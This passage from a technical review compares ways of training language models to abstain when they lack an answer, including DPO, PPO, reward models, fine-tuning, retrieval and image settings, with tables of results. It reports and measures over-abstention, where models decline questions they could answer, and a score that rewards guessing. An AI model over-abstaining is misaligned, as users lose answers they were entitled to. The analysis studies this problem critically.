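| Fixed three-level reward | 27.6% | 32.4% | 46.0% | – | – | – |
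| Knowledge feedback | 31.9% | 11.9% | 72.8% | 50.1% | 18.1% | 73.5% |

On TriviaQA, knowledge feedback cut the share of questions the model answered from about 98% to 68%. Correct answers fell by 8.8 percentage points and errors by 20.7, which is a net gain if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.43 times the value of a correct answer. PPO with the general reward model lost almost as many correct answers but removed only 2.1 points of errors, so most of the reduction in errors came from the abstention pairs.

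If the original model had abstained at random until its TriviaQA coverage fell to 68%, it would have answered about 41% of all questions correctly, compared with 50.1% after knowledge feedback. On arithmetic, the figures are 17% and 31.9%, so the trained model chose its abstentions well. The gap is smaller on GSM8K, at 14% and 17.0%. Errors there fell from 73.8% to 40.4%, but accuracy on answered questions rose only from 25.0% to 29.6%. The reward model judged GSM8K pairs less well than arithmetic ones, and the language model's abstentions were correspondingly less selective.

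The original model abstained about equally often on all four arithmetic operations. After training, it abstained on 4% of additions, 57% of subtractions, 73% of divisions and 90% of multiplications. It could have done this partly by reading the operator sign and ignoring the numbers. But it answered about 25 of the roughly 250 multiplications and got 83% of those right, so it probably also picked out the easier ones. The number of digits would be an obvious clue, and it abstained less when the numbers had fewer digits.

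The learned reward beat the fixed one, which is odd because the fixed reward was based on the true answers. The fixed-reward model was trained to maximize its score on a +1, 0, −1 scale, but it scored −4.8 per 100 arithmetic questions, worse than if it had always abstained. The knowledge-feedback model scored +20.0 on the same scale.

One possible reason is that the learned reward gives more information per response. The fixed reward for abstaining is always 0, so the language model can learn whether abstaining was right only by trying to answer. The reward model was trained on 10,000 other arithmetic questions and can score an abstention higher on a long multiplication than on a simple addition. The fixed-reward run may also have been too short, since it made only one pass over the prompts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against fixed rewards in general.

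The model fine-tuned on the chosen responses from the arithmetic pairs got 52.4% of arithmetic questions right, far more than the original, but 37.8% wrong. On GSM8K, it answered only about a fifth of the questions and got 4.7% of all the questions right. The paper treats this as a failure to generalize, but the test favours knowledge feedback, whose training included GSM8K pairs and prompts, while the fine-tuned model was trained on neither.

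### Picking the best of ten

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and use the reward model to choose among its responses. Cheng and colleagues did this with best-of-ten sampling. They initialized the reward model from their warmed-up language model and trained it on the same kind of pairs they used for DPO. For each test question, they sampled ten responses from the warmed-up model and selected the one with the highest reward score. They also used the reward model for PPO, with the same questions but newly sampled responses.

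The reward model can choose an abstention only if at least one of the ten samples is one. If the language model abstains 2% of the time, only about 18% of sets of ten samples will include an abstention. If it abstains 20% of the time, 89% will. So selection needs a warm-up too, unless the developer adds an abstention to every set of candidates.

Selection is also harder than ranking a pair, because the abstention has to score higher than every wrong answer in the set. Suppose the reward model ranks an abstention above a wrong answer 85% of the time, about as well as in the arithmetic test. With one abstention and nine wrong answers, the abstention would rank first only $0.85^9 \approx 23\%$ of the time if the reward model's mistakes were independent. But a reward model that misranks one answer to a question will often misrank the others, so the real figure should be between 23% and 85%.

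The reward model gives identical responses identical scores, so adding abstentions that all use the same sentence doesn't make the system more likely to choose one. Scores vary across different answers, and only the highest has to beat the abstention's score. Drawing more samples can therefore push the system towards answering, even on questions where it should abstain.

This method requires generating ten responses and scoring each with the reward model every time someone asks a question, whereas PPO needs its sampling only during training. A system that generates several responses could instead check whether they agree, without a reward model. *Rejection Improves Reliability* tested this with five responses and a second model call to extract each answer, which took about ten times the usual computation. On GSM8K, the check gave 20.1% correct answers and 22.9% wrong ones, both better than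 knowledge feedback. On arithmetic, it gave more correct answers than knowledge feedback (37.9%) but also more wrong ones (20.1%).

### Reward models that err towards caution

However a developer uses it, a reward model will sometimes have to score claims about facts it hasn't learned. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how it scores them in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They hypothesize that training a model on questions about facts it hasn't learned teaches it a blind guess, the single prediction that minimizes average loss over those questions. They expect the model to fall back on this guess for other unfamiliar questions.

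One experiment used reward models built from Llama 2 7B and trained to predict 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Familiar training questions came with equal numbers of correct and wrong responses. For unfamiliar questions, one reward model was trained only on correct responses and another only on wrong ones. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 1 and the second's towards 0, whether or not the response was right.

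Kang and colleagues argue that overly high scores do more harm than overly low ones. If a reward model gives a false claim a high score, reinforcement learning trains the language model to make more claims like it. They therefore wanted a conservative reward model, which gives low scores to claims it can't judge.

The method trains the reward model on responses from the same pretrained model it is built from. A question that is unfamiliar to one is then unfamiliar to the other, so the sampled response will usually be wrong and have a low score. If the responses come from a stronger model instead, many will be correct statements that the reward model cannot check, so it learns that unfamiliar claims tend to score well.

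They compared the two approaches on short biographies and on summaries of film and book plots. The conservative reward model learned from Llama 2 7B's own responses and the standard one from GPT-3.5's. An automated fact-checker labelled both sets, adding 2 points for each true claim and subtracting 3 for each false one. They then trained Llama 2 7B against each reward model with PPO.

| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plots |
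|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| PPO, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| PPO, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two PPO models made about the same number of true claims, so the improvement came from making fewer false ones. On obscure subjects, the model with the conservative reward gave shorter and vaguer descriptions. But the comparison doesn't isolate caution as the cause. Llama's own responses are also closer in style to those the reward model scored during PPO, and that alone could have made the reward model's scores more accurate.

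Knowledge feedback has the same protection, since its pairs also come from the model's own samples. But caution could do more harm when answers are short. If a reward model undervalues one true claim in a biography, the language model can drop that claim and keep the rest. A trivia answer contains only one claim, so undervaluing it turns a correct answer into an over-abstention.

### Judging what another model knows

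A reward model that starts as a copy of the language model has roughly the same gaps in knowledge, so it can't check every response and will often treat the same errors as plausible. It can still learn which questions the language model tends to get wrong. It might be especially good at this if a language model has internal information about what it knows that other models lack, because a copy would share that information.

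The evidence for such an advantage is mixed. *Generalized Correctness Models*, a 2025 paper on predicting whether answers are correct, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge their own and each other's answers on MMLU. Each was about as good at judging the other's answers as its own.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such comparisons can hide a real difference, because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. In tests of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A probe that has learned when one model will be right can therefore predict the other's success fairly well. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a probe on the model's own activations did about 5% better than a probe on another model's. Using the model's own activations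 gave no consistent advantage in maths.

Starting the reward model from the language model should help only a little with facts. A stronger reward model would get more of the answers right, but it would still need training on the weaker language model's samples to learn where that model fails.

What the reward model learns can also go out of date, because PPO changes the language model while the reward model stays fixed. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with a fixed reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty for an error. At the start, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct. One run used a penalty of about three points, which made answering worthwhile only above 75% accuracy, so at the start a model that couldn't tell easy problems from hard ones should have abstained on all of them. But within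 40 training steps, the model's accuracy on the problems it answered passed 75%, and it continued to answer 94% of all problems.

A reward model trained on the original model's answers would have kept favouring abstention on problems that the new model could solve. The fixed reward adapted because it graded each new answer. With a threshold of about 90%, the model improved too slowly, reaching only 77% and 80% in two runs, and stopped answering within 80 steps. With no answers to grade, there was no way to tell whether it was still improving.

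Maths may be an extreme case, because practice can improve a model's method across many problems, while practice on one trivia question does little to help it answer the next. For facts, the bigger difficulty is that the reward model lacks the answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) avoids this by checking each response against retrieved documents during training. The method gives 1 point for answering correctly or expressing uncertainty, and 0 for an error.

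That puts the answering threshold at 1, so only the method's KL penalty favors answering, because it penalizes moving away from the original model, which rarely abstained. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It got about 18% of all the questions right, roughly four points fewer than before. A weaker KL penalty would presumably have lowered that share further, since nothing else in the reward favors a correct answer over abstaining.

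## Does preference training keep more correct answers than fine-tuning on abstentions?

Cheng and colleagues argue that preference training keeps more correct answers than fine-tuning on abstentions. In their experiments, fine-tuning made the model too cautious, and preference training partly reversed this. Preference training does require more work, because it adds preference pairs and a second training stage, while fine-tuning takes one target per question and one round of training.

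### The comparison on Llama 2

They tested Llama-2-7b-chat on 11,313 TriviaQA questions held out from training and on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset they didn't train on. Fine-tuning, DPO, best-of-ten sampling and PPO all used the same labelled training questions, though the last three used half of them for the warm-up. The table also includes the original model with a prompt telling it to reply "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. An abstention counts as justified if the question was labelled unknown at the strict threshold of 1.0.

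| Method | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: justified abstentions | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: justified abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.36% | 29.58% | 19.75% | 41.72% |
| Fine-tuning | 28.57% | 46.19% | 15.93% | 53.99% |
| DPO | 39.30% | 38.59% | 20.91% | 45.60% |
| Best of ten | 38.37% | 40.59% | 20.55% | 47.40% |
| PPO | 35.90% | 40.57% | 23.13% | 42.08% |

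On TriviaQA, models trained with the three preference methods gave 7 to 11 percentage points more correct answers than the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model gave fewer correct answers than the original model did with only a prompt. It also made more justified abstentions than any other model, so the table alone doesn't show whether DPO made the model better at judging when to answer or just made it answer more often.

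A rough comparison suggests that DPO keeps more correct answers than a random mixture of the prompted and fine-tuned models would with the same number of justified abstentions. On TriviaQA, the mixture would match DPO's justified abstentions if a random 54% of questions went to the fine-tuned model and the rest to the prompted one, but it would get only 32.6% of questions right, against DPO's 39.3%. On Natural Questions, a mixture matched in the same way would get 18.5% right, against DPO's 20.9%.

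A model fine-tuned with a lower labelling threshold would abstain less, so it would be a stronger baseline for DPO. Cheng and colleagues trained such models, but their results tables don't split DPO's remaining responses into wrong answers and over-abstentions, so the two methods can't be compared at the same coverage.

The choice of checkpoint may also explain some of DPO's lead. When the researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss abstained on many questions the model knew, so they used the last of ten epochs instead. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the table, they kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. If that checkpoint had the same problem, a later one would have kept more correct answers. The tables also omit the warmed-up model's own results, which would show how much the preference stage added.

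Preference training has fewer over-abstentions to correct in a larger model. Fine-tuning caused them on 19.2% of questions in the 7-billion-parameter model and on 10.8% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Cheng and colleagues didn't report DPO results for the larger model.

### The reversal on Natural Questions

Cheng and colleagues' main score is the truthful rate, the share of all questions that the model either answers correctly or justifiably declines. On TriviaQA, DPO scores 77.89, above fine-tuning at 74.75 and slightly below best-of-ten sampling at 78.96. On Natural Questions, fine-tuning scores higher than DPO, at 69.92 against 66.51.

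Their explanation is that preference training encourages the model to answer more questions. Consistent with this, DPO gave 5.0 points more correct answers than fine-tuning on Natural Questions, but 8.4 points fewer justified abstentions. Only 24.65% of those questions are labeled "known", compared with 45.05% on TriviaQA, so extra attempts are more likely to fail. DPO gave more correct answers than fine-tuning on both datasets, although the method with the higher score differed between them.

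A model can get a high truthful rate on a hard test by always abstaining. On Natural Questions, such a model would score 75.35, higher than any model that Cheng and colleagues trained. Their highest-scoring model, at 72.30, was trained by hindsight instruction relabelling and was also the most cautious.

Abstaining is always right on the 8,857 ALCUNA questions, which ask about invented entities. The fine-tuned and DPO models abstained on about 98% of them, and the PPO model on 92.7%. DPO's greater willingness to answer therefore didn't extend to invented entities, though these may be an easy case. An and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned with GeoDe, abstained on 94.5% of ALCUNA questions but on only 67.6% of questions that contradict common sense. They suspect that familiar subjects make a model overconfident.

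The truthful rate also depends on the labelling threshold, because a higher threshold makes more abstentions count as justified. Suppose a fifth of the test questions are like question B, and the trained model abstains on all of them. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 then cuts the truthful rate by 20 points, even though the model's responses are the same. Truthful rates calculated with different thresholds therefore measure different things.

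### A score without labels

*Rejection Improves Reliability* avoids the labels and scores only what the model does. If $c$ is the share of correct answers and $a$ the share of abstentions, its reliability score is

$$R = (1-a)(c+a) + a\,c$$

Here $c+a$ is the share of questions without a wrong answer, and $1-a$ is coverage. The weights are meant to push a model that abstains a lot towards trying, and a model that answers everything towards caution. Multiplying out gives a simpler form:

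$$R = c + a(1-a)$$

The second term is largest when the model abstains on half the questions. Above that rate, replacing an abstention with a wrong answer raises the score. A model with 20% correct answers, no errors and 80% abstentions scores 0.36. If it instead answers 30% of the questions wrongly and abstains on 50%, it scores 0.45. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, call the score flawed because it encourages hallucination, which is true when the model abstains on more than half the questions.

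Correct-minus-wrong is a simpler score that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The table gives both scores for the fine-tuned model and the knowledge-feedback model from *Rejection Improves Reliability*.

| Test | Training | Correct | Wrong | Reliability | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Fine-tuning | 52.4% | 37.8% | 61.2 | 14.6 |
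| Arithmetic | Knowledge feedback | 31.9% | 11.9% | 56.5 | 20.0 |
| GSM8K | Fine-tuning | 4.7% | 15.5% | 20.8 | −10.8 |
| GSM8K | Knowledge feedback | 17.0% | 40.4% | 41.5 | −23.4 |

On arithmetic, fine-tuning scores higher on reliability, while knowledge feedback scores higher on correct answers minus wrong ones. On GSM8K, both rankings are reversed. Both GSM8K models also score below zero on correct minus wrong, which is worse than a model that never answers.

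Part of the trouble is that the reliability score values an abstention differently for each model. The paper also defines a version with a fixed weight $\alpha$, equal to $c + \alpha a$. This is the earlier scale of 1, $t$ and 0, with $\alpha$ as the answering threshold. The headline version sets $\alpha$ to the model's own coverage, so on arithmetic an abstention is worth 0.90 of a correct answer for the fine-tuned model and 0.44 for the knowledge feedback model. If both used 0.44, they would nearly tie, with scores of 56.7 and 56.5. If both used 0.90, knowledge feedback would score 21 points higher.

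The arithmetic result also runs against Cheng and colleagues' pattern, because fine-tuning gave far more correct answers than preference training. The most likely reason is the different fine-tuning target for mixed questions. Under Cheng and colleagues' strict labels, the target is an abstention even for a question the model gets right nine times in ten. In *Rejection Improves Reliability*, the target is the chosen response from the pair, which for a mixed question is a correct answer, so fine-tuning trained the model on arithmetic as well as on abstaining. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to reduce the number of correct answers, and the size of any reduction depends on what the developer trains the model to say on questions it sometimes gets right.

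More familiar scores have the same problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, point out that accuracy counts an abstention as an error, while the error rate over all questions counts it as a correct answer. Correct-minus-wrong scores it halfway between the two. Under any of these, a model can gain or lose by changing how often it abstains, without getting better at choosing which questions to answer. For example, withholding answers at random lowers the error rate.

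One recommendation is to compare methods at equal coverage, meaning that each model answers the same share of questions. In one example, a model answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, and another answers 80% with 90% accuracy. These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% on the 5% of questions it is most confident about. But a model trained to abstain usually has only one coverage level, and published comparisons rarely match coverage between methods.

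### The break-even price of an error

When coverage differs, it is still possible to work out how bad errors would have to be for the training to pay off. Let $c_0$ and $w_0$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers before training, and $c_1$ and $w_1$ the shares afterwards. The break-even price is the number of correct answers lost for each wrong answer avoided:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{c_0 - c_1}{w_0 - w_1}$$

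If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-\lambda$, the training raises the average score whenever $\lambda$ is above $\lambda^*$. For knowledge feedback on TriviaQA, $\lambda^*$ is $8.8/20.7 \approx 0.43$, as calculated earlier. At that penalty, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model's chance of being correct is above $0.43/1.43$, or about 30%. The training therefore suits anyone who would want the model to abstain when it is less than 30% sure.

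When most of a model's answers are wrong, even random abstention loses fewer correct answers than wrong ones. It removes both in the proportions in which the model gives them, so it loses $c_0/w_0$ correct answers for each wrong answer avoided. This ratio is the natural baseline for judging a trained model. The table gives both the baseline and the actual ratio for the models in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, measured against the original model with no system prompt.

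| Training and test | Correct lost (points) | Wrong avoided (points) | Price | Price of random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge feedback, TriviaQA | 8.8 | 20.7 | 0.43 | 1.52 |
| Knowledge feedback, arithmetic | 4.2 | 47.5 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Knowledge feedback, GSM8K | 7.6 | 33.4 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuning, GSM8K | 19.9 | 58.3 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

On arithmetic, fine-tuning raised correct answers by 16.3 points and lowered errors by 21.6. On GSM8K, the fine-tuned model lost about as many correct answers as it would have by abstaining at random. It scored higher there than knowledge feedback on correct answers minus wrong ones only because it declined about 80% of the questions on a test where most attempts fail.

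The same formula, correct answers lost divided by errors avoided, can compare the two trained models. On arithmetic, knowledge feedback produces 20.5 points fewer correct answers than fine-tuning and 25.9 points fewer errors, a ratio of 0.79. On GSM8K, fine-tuning is the more cautious option, and its ratio relative to knowledge feedback is 0.49. Correct-minus-wrong gives errors a weight of 1, which is above both ratios, so the more cautious model ranks higher on both tasks. Both rankings would reverse for a user who gave errors a weight of 0.4.

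Cheng and colleagues' TriviaQA results don't separate DPO's wrong answers from its over-abstentions, so they only put limits on how it compares with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning left 6.0% of questions with wrong answers, while DPO left 22.1% with either a wrong answer or an over-abstention. In the worst case for DPO, the whole 22.1% is wrong answers. DPO then gives 16.1 percentage points more wrong answers than fine-tuning and 10.7 points more correct ones, so choosing fine-tuning loses 0.67 correct answers for each wrong answer it avoids. However the 22.1% divides, DPO is therefore better whenever a wrong answer counts for less than about two thirds of a correct one.

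The real figure is probably higher. Suppose the DPO model was right whenever it answered a known question, which is plausible because the original model got those questions right ten times out of ten. Then it could only have erred on the unknown questions it attempted, which were 16.4% of the total. Even if it got all of those wrong, the figure would be 1.04. On the same assumption, the fine-tuned model was right on about three in ten of the unknown questions it attempted. If the DPO model matched that rate, the figure would be about 2, and DPO would be the better choice for most everyday uses, though perhaps not for medical questions.

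Trade-off ratios in other settings fall in a similar range. The ratio was 0.60 for fine-tuning in An and colleagues' experiments with retrieved documents, and about 0.31 for the weighted version of InBoL on image questions.

### Weak support on newer models

Later text-only studies give the pattern mixed support, partly because few repeat the test in the same form. In the closest comparison, *UAlign*, Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, SciQ and Natural Questions. Their fine-tuning baseline, R-Tuning, replaces the reference answer with an abstention on every question the model doesn't know. They counted a question as known if at least one of ten sampled answers was right, which is about as lenient as a labelling threshold can be.

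The table shows averages over the three datasets. "Known, correct" is the share of known questions that the model answers correctly. "Truthfulness" resembles the truthful rate but gives no credit for correct answers to questions labelled unknown.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: known, correct | Llama-3-8B: truthfulness | Mistral-7B: known, correct | Mistral-7B: truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples in the prompt, no training | 65.6% | 40.3% | 66.2% | 38.4% |
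| R-Tuning | 64.0% | 39.5% | 59.5% | 36.3% |
| DPO | 64.3% | 39.1% | 63.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 68.0% | 41.7% | 68.1% | 39.5% |

DPO and fine-tuning keep almost the same share of known answers on Llama-3-8B, but DPO keeps 3.7 points more on Mistral-7B. Both methods do worse on average than the untrained model with two worked examples in its prompt. PPO, with a reward model that judges correctness, does better than DPO and fine-tuning on both models.

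On a fourth dataset, which Xue and colleagues left out of training, DPO again scored lower on truthfulness, by 3.3 points on Llama-3-8B and 0.3 on Mistral-7B. This resembles the reversal on Natural Questions, but Cheng and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit Llama-3-8B, because DPO also produced slightly fewer correct answers to known questions on that model.

Two features of the design could explain why DPO's advantage mostly disappears. First, the DPO pairs use only wrong answers as rejected responses, so no pair trains the model against abstaining on a known question. Cheng and colleagues' recipe included such pairs, and they were the ones best placed to protect correct answers. Second, the lenient definition of "known" leaves fewer questions with an abstention as their target, so fine-tuning should lose fewer correct answers. The near tie is therefore weak evidence against preference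 training in general.

An and Xu report a larger gap, but they compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that used no preference pairs. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, and tested them on Pararel and other datasets. One fine-tuned model and one reinforcement-learning model were trained on the same data, which An and Xu had sorted into known and unknown questions using semantic entropy. The table gives the share of all questions that each model answered correctly.

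| Model and test | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Pararel | 48.8% | 45.9% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 68.4% | 24.0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5, Pararel | 44.1% | 28.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 51.7% | 10.7% | 41.6% |

On questions unlike the training data, fine-tuning lost most of the correct answers and reinforcement learning kept most of them. Llama 3 began with at most 31.6% wrong answers on TriviaQA, so even if fine-tuning had removed all of them, it would have lost at least $44.4/31.6 \approx 1.4$ correct answers for each wrong answer removed. On Pararel, where the questions resembled the training set, the fine-tuned Llama kept about 11 points more correct answers than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning may therefore lose correct answers mainly because the caution it teaches transfers badly to new kinds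 of question. The two methods also differ in format. The reinforcement-learning model writes an answer and then labels it sure or unsure, and An and Xu count "unsure" as an abstention, so the model can use its answer in deciding whether to abstain.

Reinforcement learning does not always beat fine-tuning either. Zhang and colleagues trained three open models with R-Tuning, a fine-tuning method, and with two reinforcement-learning methods, TruthRL and UCPO. They compared each result with a common alternative that filters answers after the model has written them, with both answering the same share of questions. The error rate among the answers given was higher than the alternative's by 1.5 points for TruthRL, 8.1 for R-Tuning and 9.4 for UCPO.

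Some of the extra caution from any of these methods only trades correct answers for fewer errors. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on maths problems, a larger reward for abstaining turned more errors into abstentions but also reduced correct answers. *DeclineCraft* (2026) similarly found that models trained with preference optimization to answer from documents abstained more often when they should but attempted fewer of the questions they could have answered.

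## Do the pairs work when the answer depends on documents, images or tools?

In trivia experiments, a question is unknown if the model can't answer it from memory. Many systems also give the model inputs or tools, such as search results, a photo or a calculator. A model that never learned which dwarf appears in *The Lord of the Rings* can answer "Gimli" if the right page is in its prompt, and the wrong page can mislead a model that does know. Before building any pairs, the developer has to decide in which of these cases the model should abstain.

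### Sorting questions by memory and documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. Some passages are useless, so developers often fine-tune the model on a mixture of useful and useless passages to teach it to ignore the useless ones. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) started from three models trained this way. Two of them never abstained, even when neither the passages nor the model's memory could supply the answer.

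They sorted the training questions with two tests. To test the model's memory, they sampled ten answers without passages and counted the question as known only if all ten were right, as Cheng and colleagues had done. To test the documents, they asked GPT-4o whether the three retrieved passages contained or directly implied the answer. On 100 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, compared with 76% for string matching. The two tests divide the questions into four groups, each with its own pairs.

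| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | reference answer | abstention |
| Yes | No | reference answer | abstention; wrong answer given with the passages |
| No | Yes | reference answer | abstention; wrong answer given with the passages; wrong answer given without them |
| No | No | abstention | wrong answer given with the passages; wrong answer given without them; reference answer |

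The last rejected response in the fourth group is the correct answer. Sun and colleagues depart from the usual ranking here and prefer an abstention, because they wanted to discourage answers with no evidence behind them. That is reasonable if the model could only have guessed. But when the passages don't help, this group also includes questions that the model gets right nine times in ten, and the pair teaches it to abstain on those too. Sun and colleagues didn't test removing this pair alone, so its effect on accuracy is unclear.

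The training set had 10,000 preference pairs from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}}$$

The second part is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The third trains an extra output to predict which of the four groups a question belongs to. Removing the third part made little difference, but removing the second cut the model's abstention rate on the fourth group from 65.0% to 3.5%. This fits the earlier argument for a warm-up, since the starting model never abstained and DPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce.

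### Fewer errors, with most correct answers kept

Sun and colleagues' main score, which they call accuracy, counts both correct answers and justified abstentions. For Llama 2 7B it rose from 46.2% to 64.1%. The table shows their results converted to shares of all test questions. "Before" is the model fine-tuned on mixed passages, and "after" is the same model once trained on the pairs.

| Model | Correct: before | Correct: after | Wrong: before | Wrong: after | Abstained: after |
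|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46% | 42% | 54% | 22% | 36% |
| Llama 2 13B | 52% | 49% | 48% | 26% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 46% | 53% | 22% | 32% |

On Llama 2 7B, training lost about 0.14 correct answers for each error it avoided, while abstaining at random would have lost 0.86. The true loss is probably higher, because the scoring gives no credit for correct answers in the fourth group, which includes some questions the model sometimes gets right. The model abstained on about 14% of all questions even though its memory or the passages contained the answer. Correct answers fell by only four points, so many of these abstentions probably replaced errors, which can occur when the model fails to find the answer in a passage.

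Fine-tuning the 7B model on the same chosen responses made it much more cautious. It got about 25% of questions right and 11% wrong, and abstained on the other 64%. Adding three worked examples to the prompt, two with answers and one with an abstention, brought its correct answers back up to 42%, the same as after DPO. But it then got about 30% of questions wrong, compared with 22% after DPO. So the large gap in correct answers between fine-tuning and DPO depends on how the prompt is written, and the smaller gap in errors is better evidence that the pairs help.

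Both tests for sorting the questions mattered. With the full method, Llama 2 7B correctly answered 63.7% of the questions whose answers were in its memory or the passages. This fell to 49.4% when Sun and colleagues labelled questions by the passages alone, and to 32.6% when they used memory alone. Memory alone is a poor guide because retrieval exists to supply what the model doesn't know. For 59% of the test questions in Natural Questions, the answer was in the passages but this model couldn't reliably answer from memory. Labelling by memory alone would train the model to abstain on all such questions.

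According to Sun and colleagues, Trust-Align, a 2024 method, has the opposite gap, because it trains a model to abstain when the passages are inadequate, even if the model remembers the answer. Llama 2 13B would then abstain on 1,978 TriviaQA test questions that it could answer from memory. Whether this is a mistake depends on the product, since someone who wants every claim backed by a source may prefer an abstention to a correct answer from memory.

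The caution transferred imperfectly to harder questions, such as those in HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. After training on the original three datasets, the 7B model correctly answered 30.4% of the HotpotQA questions it should have been able to answer, down from 44.3%. Training on HotpotQA itself raised the figure to 52.0%.

Sun and colleagues also trained and tested the model on passages with false facts inserted. It then abstained on 77% of the questions where the passage was false and the model didn't know the answer. That is surprisingly good, because a model that doesn't know a fact has little basis for rejecting a false version of it. The model may have had partial knowledge or learned to recognize signs that a passage had been edited.

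### When an instruction to abstain backfires

The simplest alternative to training is to tell the model to abstain when the document doesn't contain the answer. Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026), in *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, tried this with Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough for a law firm to run on its own computers. Their prompt told it to reply "Given context is not sufficient to answer" when the context was insufficient. They asked it 150 questions about Australian court cases, each once with the correct document and once with a random unrelated one.

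The model abstained on 87.3% of the questions with the wrong document, but also on 53.2% of those with the right one. Without the instruction, it answered almost every question that came with the right document, so it had been able to find the answers.

They then trained the model with DPO on 1,918 questions, each of which appeared in two pairs. The reference answer ranked above the abstention when the prompt contained the right document, and below it when the prompt contained the wrong one. Because the question and both responses are identical in the two pairs, the model can't learn which topics call for an abstention and has to use the document.

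| Document in the prompt | Abstained before DPO | Abstained after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 53.2% | 1.5% |
| Wrong | 87.3% | 99.3% |

These are the best results in any of the settings, but the test is easy. The wrong documents were random, so the model could do well just by checking whether the document and the question concerned the same case. Real legal searches tend to fail more subtly, by returning a similar clause from another contract or a similar ruling from another court. In the paper's retrieval tests on the Australian cases, 39% of the top four passages came from the wrong document under the basic method, and 25% under an improved one. The paper doesn't report how often the trained model abstained on such near misses.

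The comparison may also make the untrained model look worse than it was. When given the wrong documents without the instruction, it apparently answered 79% of the questions by saying in its own words that the information was missing, and made up answers to the rest. If so, deleting one sentence from the prompt had already removed most of the over-abstention but introduced some invented answers, and DPO mainly removed the invented answers. The study measured answer quality by similarity to the reference text, which rose from 0.853 to 0.907 with the right document, but this doesn't show how many answers were legally correct.

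### Images the model can't interpret

A model can fail on an image question for more reasons than on a trivia question. The image may not show what the question asks about, the model may misread the image, or the model may see a bridge clearly but not know who designed it. The InBoL method covers all three cases. Besides the known, mixed and unknown questions described earlier, Wang and colleagues made unanswerable ones by matching questions with the wrong images and by having GPT-4o write questions with false assumptions or missing information.

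The table shows how LLaVA-1.5-7B did on four benchmarks that weren't in its training data. A-OKVQA and GQA have questions about everyday scenes, MMBench tests a broad range of visual skills, and MMMU has university-level questions from many subjects. "DPO" is InBoL's confidence-weighted version, and the score is again correct answers minus wrong ones.

| Benchmark | Correct: original | Correct: fine-tuned | Correct: DPO | Score: original | Score: fine-tuned | Score: DPO |
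|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 78.6% | 55.5% | 72.2% | 57.1 | 47.2 | 62.1 |
| GQA | 59.7% | 50.5% | 60.4% | 19.3 | 24.8 | 33.8 |
| MMBench | 62.8% | 46.4% | 58.4% | 25.6 | 31.9 | 35.0 |
| MMMU | 34.7% | 15.2% | 19.7% | −30.6 | 0.1 | −4.0 |

On the first three benchmarks, DPO kept far more correct answers than fine-tuning did and had the best score. On MMMU, it cut accuracy from 34.70% to 19.67% and abstained on 56.67% of the questions. The score rose from −30.60 to −4.00, but a model that always abstained would have scored zero. Only about 45% of the answers it gave were right, and on this scale answering raises the score only if more than 50% of the answers are right.

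DPO's choice of when to abstain also improved less on random abstention on MMMU than on A-OKVQA. On MMMU, DPO lost 0.36 correct answers for each error it avoided, compared with 0.53 for random abstention. On A-OKVQA, the figures were 0.56 and 3.66. The model had trained on everyday photos, pictures of named things and school science questions, so it may have had little training in recognizing which expert questions it could answer. A larger model didn't help, as the 13-billion-parameter version answered more MMMU questions after DPO and scored −6.4.

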